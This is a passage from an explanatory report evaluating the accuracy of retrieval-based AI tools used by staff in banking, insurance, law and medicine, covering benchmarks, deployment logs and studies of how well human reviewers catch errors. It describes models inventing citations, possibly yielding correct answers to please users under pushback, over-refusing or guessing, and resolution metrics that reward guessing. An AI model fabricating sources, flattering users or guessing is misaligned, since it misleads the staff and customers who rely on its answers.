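| Anonymous university lab | 62.7% | 61.8% | 66.0% |

Pharos Labs and Ansvar AI took the first two places overall and were the only entrants to beat all three off-the-shelf systems in both modes. On strict correctness, however, they were level with basic RAG. Each question is worth 0.9 percentage points, so the top four systems in the easy mode were within about one question of each other. After the pushback, basic RAG led both winners by two or three questions, which could also be chance.

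The overall score multiplies eight measures, including speed, tone and conciseness, and takes the eighth root. Calculated from the published figures, the easy-mode scores are about 92 for Pharos Labs, the winner, and about 84 for basic RAG. Almost all of the difference comes from the two measures of conciseness, because Pharos Labs wrote shorter answers and cited fewer unnecessary provisions. These are useful to a compliance officer who has to check each reference, as is Pharos Labs' small advantage in citing the exact provision. But a firm that cares mainly about right answers would have gained little over a basic system that its own developers could build.

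The other three entrants did worse than basic RAG on strict correctness in both modes, so specialist development did not guarantee quality. The tone of the answers did not indicate this weakness, since 99.2% of the judgements on tone were passes.

Pushback raised some scores, although Virgolin and colleagues had thought it might make systems abandon correct answers to please the user. The unnamed search-based model improved by almost six points and the anonymous company's assistant by almost five, perhaps because the objection gave them a second chance at questions they had got wrong. The scripted conversation also contained correct statements about the Act, which may also have helped. Some other scores fell by a few points. The results give only net scores, so a system that corrected five answers and spoiled five others would show no change.

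### What counted as a failure

The two questions that systems failed most often asked whether certain supporting uses of AI, such as removing duplicate records, count as high-risk when they serve a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act. The criteria required a clear "no". Most systems answered "not necessarily", and the judge failed 45 of 48 judgements on one question and 43 of 48 on the other. (Each question has 48 because the judge graded eight systems three times in each mode.)

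A hedge may have been the better answer here, even though hedging can be a way to avoid committing to one. The hard mode's scripted conversation itself includes the explanation that narrow procedural tasks can fall outside the high-risk category unless the system profiles people. Virgolin and colleagues accept that these failures may partly reflect the question writer's preference.

Judging by the published examples, systems failed three of the ten most-failed questions in this way, because the judge required a firmer answer. They failed five because they left something out. For instance, they listed safeguards for using sensitive data to correct bias but did not mention data protection law. Only the other two involved a statement that contradicted the expected answer. In one, Pharos Labs told a company to keep logs for at least six months when, according to the criteria, it did not need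 to keep any.

With strict correctness at 89%, the share of answers containing a hallucination could be lower or higher than the remaining 11%. It could be lower because many failures were omissions or hedges. It could be higher because the judge checked only the listed criteria, so an answer that met them all would pass even if it also invented a duty. The organisers did not measure groundedness because entrants would have had to reveal what their search had retrieved, and the organisers feared that this would put companies off.

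An LLM judge, GPT-5.4, decided whether answers met the criteria. A human reviewer checked 50 of its decisions and agreed with all of them. Fifteen of the 50 were about tone. Of the 35 about correctness, 25 came from cases in which the judge had failed an answer or had been inconsistent, so the check mainly shows that the judge was right when it failed answers. Only the other ten came from its ordinary decisions. Even if all ten were passes, a sample that small might not reveal that the judge was wrong about up to a quarter of the criteria it passed. The reviewer also checked only whether the judge had applied the criteria, not whether the criteria stated the law correctly. One person wrote the criteria and another reviewed them.

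The law also changed during the test. The questions are based on the law as of 1 May 2026, but an amendment with new deadlines and prohibitions came into force on 27 July, and evaluations continued until mid-August. A tool could therefore have lost marks for keeping its documents up to date.

### Why the three results are not a trend

The best results were 65% accuracy in 2024, 81% in 2025 and 90% in 2026. Models improved over those years, but the size of the improvement can't be calculated from these figures, because the same answer would get a different grade in each study. The table applies each study's grading rules to the clerk's question about the early-repayment fee, assuming that the expected answer contains the 1% fee and the twelve-month exception.

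| Answer to the clerk | Magesh and colleagues | Vals AI, accuracy | Virgolin and colleagues, strict correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, correctly cited, exception left out | Accurate | 1 or 2 points out of 3 | Fail |
| The full rule and an invented notice period | Hallucinated | 1 or 2 points out of 3 | Pass |
| "I cannot find this in the documents" | Incomplete | Usually no points | Fail |
| The full rule, cited to the wrong page | Hallucinated | 3 points | Pass |

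A tool that gives short answers and never invents anything could rank first under the 2024 rules and last under the 2026 rules. The two later studies would deduct points for the wrong citation in the last row, but under a separate heading.

The questions differ just as much. The 2024 set was meant to be difficult and covered all of US law, including overruled cases and conflicts between courts. The law firms' questions in 2025 represented everyday practice and came with a hint about where to search. The 2026 set concerned a single statute, so a search could go wrong in far fewer places. No product appears in all three studies. Measuring progress would require retesting the same products with the same questions under the same rules. Magesh and colleagues kept half of their questions and answers unpublished so others could use them for later tests.

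### Who agrees to be tested

How products entered the studies also affects the results. Magesh and colleagues did not need vendors' consent to test products they could already use, and LexisNexis complained that the researchers had never contacted it. Vals AI tested only products from willing vendors and let vendors withdraw before publication. The organisers of the AI Act challenge approached about 50 companies, labs and individuals, and five took part. Vendors who expect to do well have more reason to accept such an invitation, so the average entrant is probably better than the average product on the market.

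The challenge illustrates how much a right to withdraw can affect published results. Entrants received their own results and could then ask the organisers to remove their names. Two did, and they had the lowest overall scores of the five. The five entrants' average strict correctness in the easy mode was 81%. If those two had withdrawn altogether, the published average would have been 87%.

Keeping the anonymous results in the published table avoids that distortion, but a customer of either unnamed vendor still cannot tell that the figures describe the tool they use. Magesh and colleagues argue that professional bodies or other third parties should run such tests, as a US government institute does for facial recognition software. A bank can also solve the problem for its own shortlist by requiring bidders to take a test on the bank's questions. A vendor could then withhold a poor result only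 by giving up the contract.

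## Records from systems in daily use

The most useful evidence about a staff tool would come from questions that employees ask at work, answered from the organisation's full document store. Usage records contain such questions, but rarely the correct answers to compare with the tool's. A bank can see from its log that a clerk asked about the early-repayment fee and that the tool replied "1%", but not whether 1% was correct. Most organisations therefore count things that are easier to measure, such as working links, thumbs-up clicks or returning users. A few have had experts check the answers.

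### Citation failures at Bloomberg

The pilot mentioned earlier, in which 55 employees asked about 4,000 questions, took place at Bloomberg, a financial information company. The tool was an ordinary RAG system. Its prompt told the model to answer only from the retrieved documents, cite their web addresses, and reply that it had insufficient information if the documents did not contain the answer.

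*EvidenT*, published in September 2026, describes three problems that users encountered in a pilot. The tool invented plausible web addresses that were not among the retrieved documents. It also cited real documents that did not contain the text behind the answer, which the paper calls citation drift. In other cases the cited document was the right one, but so long or disorganised that users struggled to find the relevant passage. The paper does not report how often each problem occurred.

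Bloomberg's remedy separates finding the evidence from writing the answer:

1. The system sends the question to several internal sources at once, such as wikis and policy manuals, and collects the documents they return.
2. A language model copies out the relevant passages word for word and notes the address of each one's document. It does not write an answer yet.
3. Ordinary software compares each passage with its document. It splits the passage into overlapping runs of five words (5-grams) and calculates what share of them also appear in the document. If the share is above 0.7, the software keeps the passage. If the share is lower but not zero, it cuts the passage down to the part that matches. If nothing matches, it looks for the passage in the other retrieved documents and corrects the address if it finds a good match there. Otherwise it drops the passage.
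4. The language model writes an answer from the remaining passages and cites an address after each sentence. A user who clicks on a citation sees the supporting text highlighted in the source.

The extra steps add about two seconds to an average response time of ten.

The overlap test works well against invented passages but can miss a wrong number. Suppose the bank's manual reads, "The fee is 1% of the amount repaid, with no fee if the loan has less than twelve months left." These 20 words contain 16 runs of five. If the model miscopies "1%" as "3%", four runs no longer match, and the overlap is 12/16 = 0.75, which still passes the 0.7 threshold. A passage of 21 words or more passes with any single word wrong. Such errors are probably uncommon, because models copy text reliably. A threshold of 0.9 would catch this error, but in Bloomberg's tests it kept only 81% of passages, compared with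 91% at 0.7.

### What Bloomberg's zero means

The Bloomberg team tested the method on about 500 questions from the pilot, using a small and a large version of the open model Llama. For comparison, they also tried two prompts in which they only asked the model to cite its sources.

| Method | Answers with invented links, small model | Answers with invented links, large model | Answers citing an expert-chosen document, small model | Answers citing an expert-chosen document, large model |
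|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for citations | 31% | 18% | 52% | 73% |
| Prompt asking for a citation after every sentence | 54% | 23% | 47% | 71% |
| EvidenT | 0% | 0% | 77% | 93% |

Asking for more citations produced more invented ones, especially from the small model. A bank that tries to make its tool more trustworthy by requiring a source for every sentence could also get more invented citations.

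The paper's "hallucination" rates count only answers that cite an address the search did not return, which is a much narrower sense of the word than usual. An answer that wrongly gives a 3% fee but links to the right manual would count as free of hallucination. EvidenT's software corrects or removes addresses that the search did not return before the model writes the answer, so the design should produce a rate of zero. The model could still invent an address while writing, but it did not do so in about 500 test answers.

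The figures of 77% and 93% are the shares of answers that cited at least one document specialists had chosen as sufficient to answer the question. The large model usually cited a suitable document, but the figures do not measure whether it reported the contents correctly. An answer that cited none of the chosen documents may still have cited a good source, because the specialists did not list every suitable document.

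The test shows that citation drift is common and that simple software can repair much of it. The small model attached the wrong address to 24% of the passages it copied, and the large model to 13.5%. The software found the right document by matching the text. This repair would help an auditor trace an answer to its source, but it would not catch a fee copied from the bank's superseded manual.

### An estimate of 21.9% from Korea

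Cho and colleagues come closer to measuring wrong answers in a live system. Their paper mainly presents a test for hallucination detectors, but an appendix reports a field test of a deployed Korean financial service. Human assessors read 2,265 of its answers and flagged 960 as errors. Financial experts then examined 434 of the flagged answers and confirmed 224 as hallucinations, which are sorted by type in the first section.

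The published estimate applies the experts' confirmation rate to all the flagged answers:

960 × (224 / 434) ≈ 495 hallucinations, and 495 / 2,265 ≈ 21.9%

The estimate assumes that the 434 answers were typical of the 960. The appendix does not explain how the team chose them, and if they started with the most suspicious ones, the estimate is too high. The estimate also assumes that the 1,305 unflagged answers contained no hallucinations, although assessors probably missed some. The table shows how much the estimate depends on these assumptions.

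| Assumption | Share of answers hallucinated |
|---|---|
| The published estimate | 21.9% |
| None of the 526 unexamined flagged answers was a hallucination | 9.9% |
| All 526 were hallucinations | 33.1% |
| Published estimate, plus missed hallucinations in 5% of unflagged answers | 24.8% |
| Published estimate, without false refusals | 20.8% |

The 21.9% figure also depends on what counts as a hallucination. Assessors flagged errors of some kind in 42.4% of answers, including answers that needed trimming, poor responses to attempts to manipulate the chatbot, and outdated reference documents. Cho and colleagues list outdated documents separately from hallucinations, so the 21.9% might not include an answer that faithfully repeated the 2% fee from an old manual.

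It is unclear whether the users were staff or customers. The appendix calls the exercise an "internal field test", which suggests that employees took part, but it never identifies the users. It also calls the system a "financial chatbot", and the paper's introduction discusses chatbots as a way of providing financial services, so employees may have been testing a product meant for customers. The manipulation attempts suggest that some testers were trying to make the chatbot fail. The 21.9% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often a staff tool errs on ordinary questions, though it shows that a deployed RAG system can have a high error rate.

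### Training a banking model to say "I don't know"

Many of the Korean hallucinations were false acceptances, which a model that abstained more reliably could have avoided. *FinRAG-12B* (Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues, 2026) describes how a banking model was trained to do this, starting from Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. Some of the training examples paired a real banking question with passages that were on the right subject but lacked the answer, and the target reply was "I don't know".

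The model kept guessing when there were too few of these examples and refused questions it could have answered when there were too many. The team tried shares from 10% to 30% and reported that 22% worked best.

By the paper's own counts, 17,795 of the 98,648 training examples, or 18.0%, teach refusal. The 22% figure comes from dividing 17,795 by the other 80,853 examples. The team trained the model in two stages and used the refusal examples only in the second, where they made up 46%. Anyone copying the method needs to know which of these shares to aim for. The order of training also mattered, since the model refused 46.5% of test questions when the team mixed all the data together.

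The test consisted of 258 questions from three financial institutions, with five retrieved passages for each question. FinRAG-12B abstained on 12.0% of the questions, the original Gemma model on 4.3%, and GPT-4.1 on 20.2%. Katerenchuk and colleagues describe Gemma's rate as unsafe and GPT-4.1's as excessive, but readers cannot judge this without knowing how many questions had no answer in the passages, and Katerenchuk and colleagues report only that there were "some".

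The model trained on mixed data refused 120 questions, and according to the paper, 39% of those refusals were correct, so at least about 47 of the 258 questions were unanswerable. FinRAG-12B refused only 31, so even if all its refusals were right, it answered at least 16 questions that it should have refused. GPT-4.1 refused 52, which might be close to the right number. This estimate relies on a single rounded percentage, and it fits the paper's accuracy scores only if those scores exclude the unanswerable questions. Still, it casts doubt on the claim that a 12.0% refusal rate is the right balance.

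A model that refuses more often also doesn't necessarily refuse the right questions. An earlier version of the model, trained in the same two stages, refused 34 questions, and 56% of those refusals were correct. It refused about 15 questions that it could have answered and tried to answer at least 28 that it could not. A bank would find these two counts more useful than the overall abstention rate.

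FinRAG-12B is in use at more than 40 financial institutions, mainly by their customers. The paper opens with a customer asking a bank's virtual assistant about the penalty for paying off a mortgage early. A clerk could ask the same question, and the training method would suit a staff tool, but the results do not show how the model would perform with employees' questions and internal manuals.

### An insurer's call centre

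*Implementing Retrieval Augmented Generation Technique on Unstructured and Structured Data Sources* (Murtaza, Nie and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for call-centre staff at John Hancock, the American arm of the Canadian insurer Manulife. Staff use it to look up answers for customers on the phone. The tool searches general policy documents, staff notes and a database of individual customers' policies. GPT-3.5 writes the answer, and GPT-4 rates from 1 to 5 how well the retrieved text supports it. Staff see this rating and can also rate the answer themselves.

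The data do not support the paper's strong claim that the tool has "consistently generated accurate, grounded answers without hallucinations since May 2024". Between May and November 2024, staff and their managers asked 27,471 questions and rated 1,302 of the answers, or 4.7%. Of the rated answers, 52% received five stars for accuracy.

The other 48% were not necessarily wrong. A user might give four stars to a correct answer that was badly worded, and people who rate answers may be unusually pleased or annoyed. Nobody checked the remaining 95% of answers, and the paper gives no count of errors found by experts, so the ratings can't show that hallucinations were absent.

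Ratings dropped between weeks 12 and 14, when staff were asking about a policy missing from the index and the tool gave ambiguous answers based on another source. The prompt told the model to decline only if the search returned nothing. A similarity search almost always returns something, so this instruction rarely applies when the right document is missing. The bank's tool would have the same weakness with the loan from the acquired lender. Ratings recovered after the developers added the missing data and changed the prompt.

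GPT-4's average weekly rating stayed above 4 throughout, including those three weeks. The model compared each answer with the retrieved text, and an answer can agree with a passage about the wrong policy. The staff knew the products and noticed the problem, but a bank that watched only the automatic score would have had no reason to investigate.

Both models are now old, and newer ones would probably write better answers from the same passages. A missing document would still be missing.

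### Answers checked in hospitals and clinics

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, studied 16 clinics in Kenya run by the company Penda Health between July and September 2024. Clinicians could press a button to send their visit notes to GPT-4o and receive comments on the diagnosis and treatment. Physicians then checked a large number of the answers that clinicians had received during real consultations. The system did not retrieve documents, so its error rate does not transfer to a RAG tool, but the study shows what checking live answers directly can reveal.

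Physicians reviewed 1,469 responses and found hallucinations in 50, or 3.4%. In 14 of the 50, the model had misread an abbreviation or a drug name. For example, it took "FGC" to mean "female genital circumcision" when the clinician meant "fair general condition".

More than twice as many responses, 115 (7.8%), contained potentially harmful recommendations. The most common problems were unsuitable medication and failure to mention an important possible diagnosis. Counting only hallucinations would have missed the omitted diagnoses and underestimated the danger.

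Clinicians appeared to adopt 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations at least in part, although follow-up found no patient who had come to harm. The tool also reduced or removed a risk in the clinician's notes in 118 cases. Before the model commented, there were safety concerns with the clinicians' notes in 37% of visits.

Staff at Stanford's hospitals use ChatEHR to ask questions about a patient's record. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, report that 1,075 trained users held 23,000 sessions in the first three months after its launch. The most common request was for a summary. An automatic method split summaries from a sample of sessions into individual claims and compared each with the record. It found an average of 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary.

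Here a hallucination is a statement that the record does not support, and an inaccuracy is one that the record contradicts. Most other studies would count both as hallucinations, and together they average 2.33 per summary. If these errors were spread randomly across summaries, about 90% of summaries would contain at least one. The real share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster and some may be false alarms, as in the Luxembourg study.

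Duke University's hospitals use a similar tool, Scout, which attaches a citation to every claim it makes about a patient. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,635 users completed 80,465 tasks with Scout in 11 months. The study did not measure the accuracy of Scout's answers in these tasks. It cites a randomised trial from 2025, in which clinicians finished tasks 37.6% faster with Scout and produced work that was no less accurate. Reviewers also checked 187 of Scout's claims by hand and found no fabricated content.

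Finding no fabrications in 187 claims is a good result, but the sample is too small to rule out a low error rate. If 1.6% of all claims were fabricated, about one in twenty samples of this size would still contain no fabrications. With a 1.6% rate, about 15% of answers with ten claims each would include at least one. The check also looked only for invented content, so it would not have caught statements that matched the record but were out of date or irrelevant to the question.

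A Japanese university hospital tested its own system on prepared questions rather than in daily use, but the results show which staff questions are likely to produce wrong answers. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) compares a fixed search with a version that lets the model explore the documents using several tools. On 180 questions, the fixed search was 81.3% accurate and the version with tools 97.2%. Both did well on simple look-ups (96.3% and 100%). Most of the difference came from 30 questions that required filtering or counting, on which the fixed search scored 16.7% and the version with tools 87.8%.

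Bank staff might ask a question that requires looking up a fact, such as "What is the early-repayment fee?", or one that requires counting, such as "How many of our loans have no early-repayment fee?" A fixed search that returns a handful of passages may miss most of the loans, and the model will then count only the loans in those passages. A bank can use its log to find out how often staff ask counting questions and whether it needs a more elaborate system.

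These records come from particular banks, insurers and hospitals. Their error rates should not be applied to drug companies, power plants or government offices, whose staff work with different documents and ask different questions.

### Why satisfied users are weak evidence of accuracy

Thumbs-up buttons cost little and collect opinions from the people who do the work. They measure whether someone liked an answer, which depends partly on whether it was right. A clerk who does not know that the fee has changed may well give a thumbs-up to a clear, well-cited answer of 2%, and may reject a correct answer because it is too long.

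Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, examined 74,729 interactions with a language-model tool at an academic medical centre. Only 1,196 (1.6%) had a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Nurses gave feedback more often than average, while junior doctors used the tool frequently but rarely rated it, so the ratings do not represent all users equally.

In the last 19 weeks of the study, about 39% of the rated answers analysed received a thumbs-down. If a similar share of all ratings were thumbs-downs and every unrated answer counted as acceptable, the rejection rate would be only about 0.6%. Neither figure is an error rate, because annoyed users may be more likely to rate an answer, and users who do not notice a mistake have no reason to report it.

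Unell and colleagues also tried to predict a thumbs-down before the tool had written its answer. They scored their predictions by how often a rejected question ranked above an accepted one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Predictions based only on the question's wording scored about 0.62, and adding the user's job and department and the language model in use raised the score to 0.72. Different groups seem to have different standards or needs, so a tool's approval rating could rise because a more easily pleased department has started using it.

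Bloomberg's figures from daily use have the same limits. Over five months, more than 200 employees used a system based on EvidenT. Thumbs-up feedback was 28% higher in relative terms than for the earlier RAG system. That could mean a rise from 50% to 64% or from 70% to 90%, but the paper doesn't include the starting level or the number of ratings. Users' ratings of relevance rose by 19%, and 90% of users kept using the tool. According to the paper, the search, the interface and the mix of users may also have affected these results.

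Retention, the share of people who continue to use a tool, is an even weaker measure of accuracy. At Duke, 59.8% of new users returned in the month after their first, and 45.9% were active in the sixth month. These figures don't show that Scout is less accurate than Bloomberg's tool, because some doctors may rarely need to search a long record, and the figures come mostly from people who joined before Scout was widely available. Employees may also keep using an unreliable tool because it is faster than searching by hand, or because their employer has removed the old system.

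Wrong answers can even raise the number of resolved queries. Katerenchuk and colleagues compared FinRAG-12B with an older model at a large American credit union, using 3,297 customer queries from May to December 2025. The share resolved without help from a person rose from 77.4% to 84.5%, too large a difference to put down to chance. User satisfaction rose from 59.5% to 62.9%, which could be due to chance.

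If a customer is given the wrong fee, believes it and ends the chat, the query counts as resolved. If the assistant admits that it cannot find the fee and passes the customer to an employee, the query counts as unresolved, even though this is the better outcome. Measuring resolution therefore creates the same incentive to guess as the tests that give no credit for abstaining. The increase at the credit union may reflect better answers, but nobody can tell from this figure alone.

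A bank can estimate the accuracy of its tool from its own log by drawing answers at random, rated or not, and having someone who knows the current rules check them. If 20 out of 400 answers are wrong, the true error rate is probably between 3% and 8%. Such a sample would be a better guide to accuracy than the 1,302 ratings that the insurer's staff chose to give, provided that the checker recognises the errors.

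## What expert review catches and what it misses

Organisations that use these tools mostly rely on a person to catch wrong answers. That person may be the clerk on the phone, a specialist who approves outgoing letters, or an auditor who reads the answers months later. Experiments show that trained professionals overlook many errors in fluent text, so an organisation needs to know how many of its tool's errors each kind of check is likely to catch.

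### Who checks, and when

Users can check an answer themselves before it does any harm, and this needs no extra staff. A clerk who opens section 7 of the lending manual will notice that the tool left out the twelve-month exception. But clerks often check while a customer waits, and they asked the tool because they did not know the answer.

A second expert can approve an answer before anyone uses it, which works better for a letter or court filing than for a phone call. The second review adds less protection if both readers look at the same evidence, because they can miss the same errors. Suppose each reader catches 70% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, only 9% of errors get past both (0.3 × 0.3). But suppose a fifth of all errors come from superseded manuals, and neither reader can spot them because the cited page agrees with the answer. To catch 70% overall, each reader must catch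 87.5% of the other errors. If their misses among those are unrelated, about 21% of all errors get past both.

In later sampling, an expert checks some answers days or weeks after staff received them. This is too late to stop a customer from paying the wrong fee, although the bank can refund the money. Later sampling is mainly useful for measuring how often the tool is wrong, as physicians did with the live answers from the Kenyan clinics.

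Experts can also maintain the documents and test questions. Removing the 2023 manual from the search takes a few minutes and prevents the same error for every clerk. The Berlin hospital improved its document after doctors found errors, and the insurer added the missing policy data. If a test still listed 2% as the correct fee after March 2026, it would mark the right answer wrong.

### Doctors given wrong answers

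Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors check AI-written drafts. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area worked through 18 simulated patient messages, each with an AI-written reply that the doctor could edit before sending. Four of the replies contained errors.

Twenty doctors each reviewed four faulty draft replies. On average, they missed two-thirds of them, and only one doctor corrected all four. At least 13 doctors missed each faulty reply, and the average was just over 13 per reply, so the four must have been almost equally hard to catch. In a survey, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

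The simulation may have made doctors less careful than they would be with real patients. But 22% of the drafts were faulty, and reviewers who see errors far less often may be less alert than these doctors were.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes another trial, involving 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. In mid-2025, each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and their usual references. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

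Three physicians graded the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9%, and those given some faulty ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. The top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the group with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% in the other group.

These averages include the three cases for which both groups received the same advice. If the second group did as well as the first on those, it named the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases with faulty advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the advice, so the effect on doctors who read it may be larger. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether doctors would have done better without the tool. The training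 clearly did not fully protect doctors from faulty advice, but the trial doesn't show whether it helped, because every participant had been trained.

In records from the Kenyan clinics, clinicians also appeared to adopt 58% of the potentially harmful recommendations at least in part.

### Lawyers with a retrieval tool

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with a legal research product. The trial measured the quality of the finished work rather than how well people spot mistakes, because the researchers did not plant errors. The participants were 127 law students at the universities of Minnesota and Michigan, not practising lawyers. Each completed six assignments, such as an email to a client, a legal memo and an analysis of a complaint. They did two without AI, two with Vincent AI, a RAG tool from vLex, and two with o1-preview, an OpenAI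 reasoning model without a legal database (Needham, 2025, *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*).

Students' finished work contained 3 hallucinations when they used Vincent and 11 when they used o1-preview, according to LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025). Students without AI produced about as many as those with Vincent. Hallucinations were rare in all three conditions, each of which covered about 250 pieces of work. The difference between the two tools is suggestive but could be due to chance. If each of the 14 hallucinations had been equally likely to come from either tool, a split at least this uneven would happen about 6% of the time.

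These counts cannot give a catch rate because Vincent may have produced few hallucinations, or many that the students removed with the help of its sources. Still, people who use a retrieval tool and check its work can end up with no more invented material than people working alone, at least among students who knew they would be graded.

Both tools improved the overall quality of the work in four of the six assignments, mainly by making the writing clearer, better organised and more professional. The evidence that they improved accuracy was mixed. This combination is awkward for a supervising lawyer, because untidy writing is one sign that a junior's memo needs a closer look, and a tool that improves style more than content removes that sign.

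### Why people accept wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when there is evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation. A person may fail to look for an error, as the doctors editing replies may have done, or may have the right answer and give it up because the machine disagrees.

An older experiment shows the second form most clearly. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

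| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of the ratings wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The AI system was imaginary and did not write text, so these rates don't apply to a question-answering tool. The review suggests that a language model's fluent, confident wording could strengthen the bias, but the studies it covers did not test this directly.

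Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI advice made a right decision about ten times as likely, while wrong advice lowered their accuracy below what they achieved without AI. A clerk whose tool is right 94% of the time will usually do well to believe it, but the other 6% of answers are hard to doubt because they look the same as the correct ones.

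### Whether citations, highlights and warnings help

The same review reports that a tool's explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It also reports that people defer to the machine more when its output is harder to check. A bank should therefore prefer features that make an answer quicker to check, such as a link that opens section 7 at the right sentence, to features that make it more persuasive, such as a paragraph in which the model explains why the fee is 1%.

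The evidence that such links help staff catch errors is thin. EvidenT's highlighted sources earned more thumbs-up clicks at Bloomberg, but those clicks don't measure how many errors staff caught. *Building a better lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and Norkute, 2024) gave 206 law students AI-generated highlighting or summaries of legal complaints, but measured how efficiently they worked rather than whether they noticed mistakes. The law students who used Vincent had sources to check and left few hallucinations in their work, but Vincent and o1-preview also differ in other ways, so the citations may not be the reason.

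A highlighted passage helps the clerk catch an answer that doesn't match its source, such as a 3% fee when the source says 1%. It won't expose the 2% fee from the 2023 manual, because the manual does say 2%, and it may make the clerk more confident in that answer. If the tool highlights "The fee is 1% of the amount repaid" and the exception is in the next paragraph, the clerk may stop reading too early. The review *For the record*, which covers clinical notes drafted from recorded speech, makes a similar point about omissions, which are hard to find because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there.

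A checklist may help expert reviewers catch errors they would otherwise miss. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, asked scientists to judge a RAG tool's answers about papers they had written themselves, which makes them about as expert as a reviewer can be. The team sorted the errors in 68 answers into 20 patterns, such as invented technical terms and fabricated citations, and then showed the list to ten more scientists. These scientists had readily found incorrect or incomplete answers on their own, and after seeing the list they seemed to find subtle hallucinations and citation errors they had overlooked. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the answers a second time. A bank could still easily adapt the idea by giving reviewers a short list for checking whether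 the edition is current, whether there are exceptions and whether the passage covers this type of loan.

A general warning that "AI can make mistakes" is unlikely to help much. It appears beside every answer, so staff can't tell from it which ones to doubt, and the Pakistani doctors had received 20 hours of much more detailed warnings. A warning only on doubtful answers would be more useful, but the bank would need a way to identify them.

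### How many errors remain after review

Three quantities determine how many wrong answers are left after review: the share of answers that are wrong (e), the share of those wrong answers that reviewers see (h), and the share of the wrong answers they see that they catch and correct (c). The share of answers still wrong is

e × (1 − h × c)

In a hypothetical example, a bank's tool gives 1,000 answers, of which 60 are wrong, and reviewers catch 70% of the errors they see. If they review every answer, they catch 42 errors and miss 18, so 1.8% of the answers are still wrong. If they review a random fifth, they see about 12 errors and catch about 8, which leaves 5.2% wrong. If they review the fifth ranked most doubtful, and it contains 60% of the errors, they see 36 and catch about 25, which leaves 3.5% wrong.

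The 70% catch rate is optimistic, because the doctors who edited replies caught only a third of the errors. The table shows both rates and a weaker ranking that puts only 45% of the errors in the top fifth.

| Answers reviewed | Errors among them (of 60) | Still wrong if reviewers catch 70% | Still wrong if they catch a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 60 | 1.8% | 4.0% |
| A random 200 | 12 | 5.2% | 5.6% |
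| The top-ranked 200, holding 60% of errors | 36 | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| The top-ranked 200, holding 45% of errors | 27 | 4.1% | 5.1% |

Reviewing fewer answers carefully can catch more errors than reviewing all of them quickly. Suppose the bank can spare about 33 hours for the 1,000 answers, which allows two minutes for each answer or ten minutes for each of the top-ranked 200. If reviewers catch a third of errors in two minutes and 70% in ten, 4.0% of the 1,000 answers are still wrong after the quick review and 3.5% after the careful one. These catch rates are assumptions, and a bank would have to measure its own. It can do so by mixing answers with known errors into the reviewers' normal work, as the experiments with doctors did, and removing them before anyone acts on them.

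The calculation also assumes that reviewers never change a right answer to a wrong one and that they review answers before anyone uses them. If the bank samples answers after use, the table shows only which errors the bank can correct at that point.

The bank should keep a small random sample even if it has a good ranking. In the example, 18% of the top-ranked 200 answers are wrong, three times the true rate of 6%, so a report based on those alone would overstate the tool's error rate. The random sample would also reveal errors that the ranking places near the bottom.

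### What a check costs

Human checking can remove most errors in some settings. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence, so it is probably easier to spot than a wrong fee, which reads as smoothly as the right one. In simulations covered by the same paper, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note.

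Checking can use up the time that a tool saves. Researchers at Dartmouth compared AI-drafted replies to patients with replies written by healthcare professionals, and analysed 146,000 doctor-patient conversations. They conclude that doctors may spend more time editing the drafts than they would spend writing their own replies (Dartmouth, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026). The dentists and students in the endocarditis study took about 70% longer with a model's help.

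The law students, by contrast, saved time. They finished five of the six assignments 14% to 37% faster with Vincent and 12% to 28% faster with o1-preview, including any checking they chose to do. A long memo takes hours to write and its main sources take less time to check, whereas a doctor can write a short reply almost as fast as they can correct one. Lawyers would save less time if they checked the AI's work by repeating all the research, which took about 23 minutes per question without generative AI in the Vals AI study.

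### Detectors that compare the answer with its sources

Detectors, which automatically flag doubtful answers, can select the one-fifth of answers that reviewers see. One kind is an LLM judge that checks whether the retrieved passages support the answer.

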